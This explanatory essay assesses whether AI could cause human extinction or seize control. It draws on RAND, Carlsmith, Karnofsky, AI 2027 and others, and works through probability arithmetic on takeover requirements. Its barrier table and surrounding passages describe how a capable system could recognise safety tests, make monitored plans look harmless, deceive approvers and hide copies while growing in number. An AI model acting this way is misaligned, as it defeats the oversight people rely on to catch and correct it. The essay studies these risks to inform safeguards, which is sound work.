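In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis. They had hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

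Vermeer and his colleagues examined three dangers that people already see as threats to humanity: nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. For each, they looked for a way AI could use it to kill everyone. This standard is very demanding, because a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

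The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The researchers found "no plausible way" for AI to do so with nuclear weapons. They could not tell whether disease was a likely route, but did not rule it out. They concluded that deliberately heating the planet could cause extinction, but were unsure what AI would contribute. In all three cases, extinction was plausible only if someone or something intentionally sought it.

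A system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to stay hidden for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

The last requirement follows from the scale of the goal. Society would collapse well before the last survivors died, so the system would have to keep acting after the people who ran the power stations it depended on were gone.

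Vermeer's team concluded that a system lacking any of the four requirements would fail. Superior reasoning is not one of them and would matter only as a way of meeting them. The objective differs from the other three because it concerns what a system tries to do rather than what it can do.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied that the researchers should have studied how an AI system could take control rather than how it could cause extinction. Those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's nine million people. On this view, an AI system would only have to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

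If the Observatory is right, three of the four requirements become much easier to meet. A system that already ruled would have little need to hide. It could order people to connect it to whatever equipment it lacked and to build the robots that would eventually replace them. The fourth requirement, the objective, would be no easier to meet. Vermeer's team could therefore be right that exterminating a civilisation that is fighting back would be extremely hard, even if extermination would be fairly easy for a system that nobody could resist.

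The Observatory's example is less helpful for understanding how an AI system would gain control. German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days before the bombing of Rotterdam, and Germany had enough soldiers to occupy the country. Dutch officials and workers then kept it running. The number of deaths in Rotterdam therefore greatly understates what the occupation required. The occupation also ended after five years, when foreign armies defeated Germany. An AI system would have to overcome every army before it ruled the whole world, though there would then be no foreign armies left to defeat it.

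The Observatory also objected that a system much cleverer than the researchers would not have to limit itself to the three dangers they chose. This is a good criticism of the nuclear verdict, because three people's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists. It is less of a problem for the list of requirements, since most of them would apply to almost any method.

Losing control of an AI system is also different from coming under its control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a widely used definition of loss of control, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Copies hidden on private machines could meet that definition, but the Observatory's argument depends on a stronger outcome, in which the system controls people.

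### Needing everything, or needing only one route

Suppose a plan has four requirements and a system has a 50 percent chance of meeting each. If the requirements are independent, its chance of meeting all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. If a system that meets one requirement always meets them all, the chance is 50 percent.

Having several routes to a goal also raises the chance of success. If five independent routes each have a 6.25 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9375^5, or about 28 percent. But if all five routes depend on the same four requirements, the chance stays at 6.25 percent. Correlation between routes therefore makes success less likely, even though correlation between the requirements of a single route makes it more likely.

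Superior reasoning would make the requirements correlated because it helps with most of them. A system good enough to deceive its monitors would probably also be good at winning over helpers, finding security flaws and designing robots. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of reasoning far better than people. If it does, it has a 90 percent chance of meeting each requirement, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10 percent. Each requirement still has a 50 percent chance overall, as before. But the chance of meeting all four is now 0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4, or about 33 percent, which is more than five times the figure for independent requirements.

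For RAND's list, 33 percent overstates the effect, because reasoning well does not give a system the objective of killing everyone. If there is an independent 50 percent chance that the system has that objective, and reasoning affects only the other three requirements, the combined probability falls to about 18 percent.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that the other requirements depend less on reasoning than they do in this example. AI systems surpassed mathematicians at some proofs while an AI-run shop was losing money, and much of their advantage in changing opinions came from throughput. But widespread commercial use could also let one system meet several requirements at once, if companies give it accounts, staff and robots.

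### Estimating a chain of steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deals with correlation by estimating each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. His argument has six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070:

1. People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand what having power over people would allow, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.
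2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

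Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

These probabilities can be multiplied because each one already takes the earlier steps into account. In the example where reasoning affects all four requirements, a system has a 50 percent chance of meeting the first. If it does, its chance of meeting the second rises to 82 percent, because its success suggests that it is a good reasoner. Its chances of then meeting the third and fourth are 89 and 90 percent, and the product of all four is again about 33 percent. Using 50 percent for every requirement would badly underestimate the risk.

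Small changes to the probability of every step in a long chain can also change the total a lot. If all six of Carlsmith's steps had the same probability, raising it from about 61 percent to about 68 percent would double the total from 5 percent to 10 percent.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying the same list of factors for every kind of disaster, because a single zero makes the product zero. A system that people could shut down within an hour might score zero for persistence, yet one action in that hour could have lasting effects. A system without tools could still cause harm through someone who followed its advice. They therefore list different factors for AI systems acting on their own, malicious users, badly run organisations and competition between developers. In malicious use, for example, the AI system needs little autonomy because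 a person supplies the plan.

They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and an 80 percent chance that humanity would then avoid permanent loss. Catastrophes contribute 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percentage points, to the risk of permanent loss. If there is also a 3 percent chance that people permanently lose control without a catastrophe, the total is 5 percent, and an analyst who looked only at catastrophes would miss more than half of it. These numbers are also invented. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates, but their framework shows what an estimate should include.

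### Outthinking people, outnumbering them, or being handed control

Analysts who agree that a takeover needs several inputs disagree about where a system would get them. Some argue that superior reasoning is enough, because a system that outthinks everyone could use that advantage to obtain everything else.

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems automate AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. But in the worse of its two endings, people hand them many of the other inputs they need. The American and Chinese governments, each afraid of falling behind, give the systems authority and let them build an economy run by robots. The systems kill people only once robots can replace human workers. The scenario's detail lets readers check each step, but it also makes the whole sequence less likely to come true than any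 single step.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity by outnumbering people, even if they were no cleverer. He assumes that a system able to do roughly anything a remote worker can do will arrive around 2036. By his estimate, training such a system takes vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

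Karnofsky's scenario depends mainly on computing power and coordination. At the 2026 price of about $48,000 a year for a copy on two H100s, 300 million copies would cost over $14 trillion a year, so computing would have to become far cheaper and more plentiful. The copies would also have to be able to work together against people, and agent teams have so far done best on work that a program can check.

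Karnofsky accepts that people could turn off the servers. He expects the AI copies to behave well while their numbers grow, then get computers of their own with the help of human allies or by faking normal work for a company. He would expect some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions can quickly go from peace to fighting when they see a chance to act together. That describes successful revolutions, but many others fail because someone informs on the plotters.

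People could also gradually hand control to AI systems without meaning to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, distinguishes passively ceding control from cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Researchers at RAND report that governments, including the US government, are rapidly building AI into systems ranging from administration to national defence. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep their formal authority while losing the knowledge and organisation needed to use it.

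This scenario requires the least reasoning, because it depends mainly on access that people provide. Its weak point is permanence, since showing that people could not realistically reverse the situation is harder than showing that turning the system off would be expensive. Chin (2025) complains more generally in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that writers on catastrophic risk rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could become such a threat.

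Carlsmith's argument combines all of these elements. The systems he describes are better than people at some important tasks, and they get their start when companies and governments deploy them. He does not assume a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant system. Many competing systems could leave humanity without power, just as chimpanzees have no say in human affairs even though no one person rules the world. He also notes that a system seeking power might well fail, for example because AI might also have strengthened the defences it had to hack.

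Like RAND's study, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a danger that depends on several conditions at once. A system would have to combine many abilities, in sequence and over a long period in the real world, and tend to use them against people's wishes. The danger also depends on where people use the system, because that determines how critical the surrounding systems are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot, for instance, has far fewer opportunities to copy itself than a system that manages cloud computers.

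Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that this combination was beyond current systems. The Singapore Consensus repeated the conclusion in August, as did Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) in September. But both relied on the February report, so neither independently confirms it. Developers had also released much stronger models by then. METR's finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments suggests that AI systems are gaining some of the required abilities before others.

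### Barriers that hold and barriers that delay

People can withhold anything a system needs, so the same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If four barriers each fail half the time, about 6 percent of attempts get past all of them when the failures are independent, but 50 percent do when one skill defeats all four, because the barriers then fail together. A system that reasons better is dangerous partly because several common safeguards depend on people noticing when something is wrong.

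| Barrier | What a better reasoner could do about it | What protection would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Recognise the test and behave well | Little, unless people can inspect its goals directly |
| People who read its messages and plans | Make each step look harmless | A delay, while it works more slowly to avoid notice |
| Approval by one official | Persuade or deceive the official | A delay, though the official might report it |
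| Approval by several people with separate sources of information | Deceive all of them consistently | More, if they check facts for themselves |
| Equipment with no connection to a network | Get a person to operate or connect it | A lot, while the people in charge refuse |
| A shortage of robots and chips | Plan production better and waste less | The time it takes to build factories |
| Measures that limit harm from any cause, such as watching for new diseases | Look for a harm they don't cover | Most of it |

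The barriers near the top are the most vulnerable to better reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can already distinguish tests from real use. Training can make this worse because, as Carlsmith points out, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies people would detect.

The barriers further down are more reliable because a clever idea is not enough to get past them. However well an AI system reasons, it cannot send a command to a valve that only turns by hand. It has to get a person to turn it, so the barrier is as strong as that person's judgement. Experiments have not shown how often AI could persuade someone to take a grave risk, so it is unwise to rely on a single safeguard.

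A physical barrier, such as a shortage of capable robots, can also disappear without anyone meaning to remove it. Other researchers at RAND warn that if millions of robots are already in use, a software update might be enough to put them under the control of a hostile AI system.

Bengio and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards because each has weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the number of checks matters less than whether they share a model, a source of data or a mistaken assumption. Two human reviewers who read the same AI-written summary offer little more protection than one, but a reviewer and a locked door would probably fail for different reasons.

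An off switch works well when people know which system is dangerous and where it runs. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Better reasoning would mostly help a system avoid detection, so people could still use a perfectly reliable switch too late.

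Barriers that only delay a system are worthwhile if people use the time. Suppose a system needs six months to get around a restriction. If its developer needs four months to notice the attempt and respond, the restriction has worked, but if the developer needs a year, the restriction has achieved very little. Carlsmith hopes that weaker systems will be caught misbehaving while they are still easy to stop, but he doubts that these warnings will be enough. More capable systems would be better at predicting which behaviour people would catch, so warnings could become rarer even if the problem remained. Some developers might also ignore the warnings, for profit or to stay ahead of a rival.

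The best place for a barrier depends on how the system would get its inputs. Limiting computing power helps most against a takeover by sheer numbers, because running hundreds of millions of copies takes an enormous number of chips. It helps much less when people hand over control, since a single well-placed system could hold a great deal of authority. In that case, it matters more to keep trained staff who can take the work back. Almost any barrier might only delay a system that could outthink everyone, and the surest safeguard is not to build it.

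*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe AI. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people greatly value the benefits AI is likely to bring, and extinction is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve surveillance for pandemics and fund research on AI safety. Most of these measures would help whether the threat came from AI or from people.

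The disagreement is partly about how to weigh benefits against risks, but it also depends on how correlated the requirements are. If they are largely independent, people can guard each one separately and keep developing AI. If superior reasoning would let an AI meet nearly all of them, separate safeguards offer much less protection, and the case for a halt is stronger. But a halt would be hard to achieve, because rival governments would have to coordinate well enough to trust that none of them was cheating.
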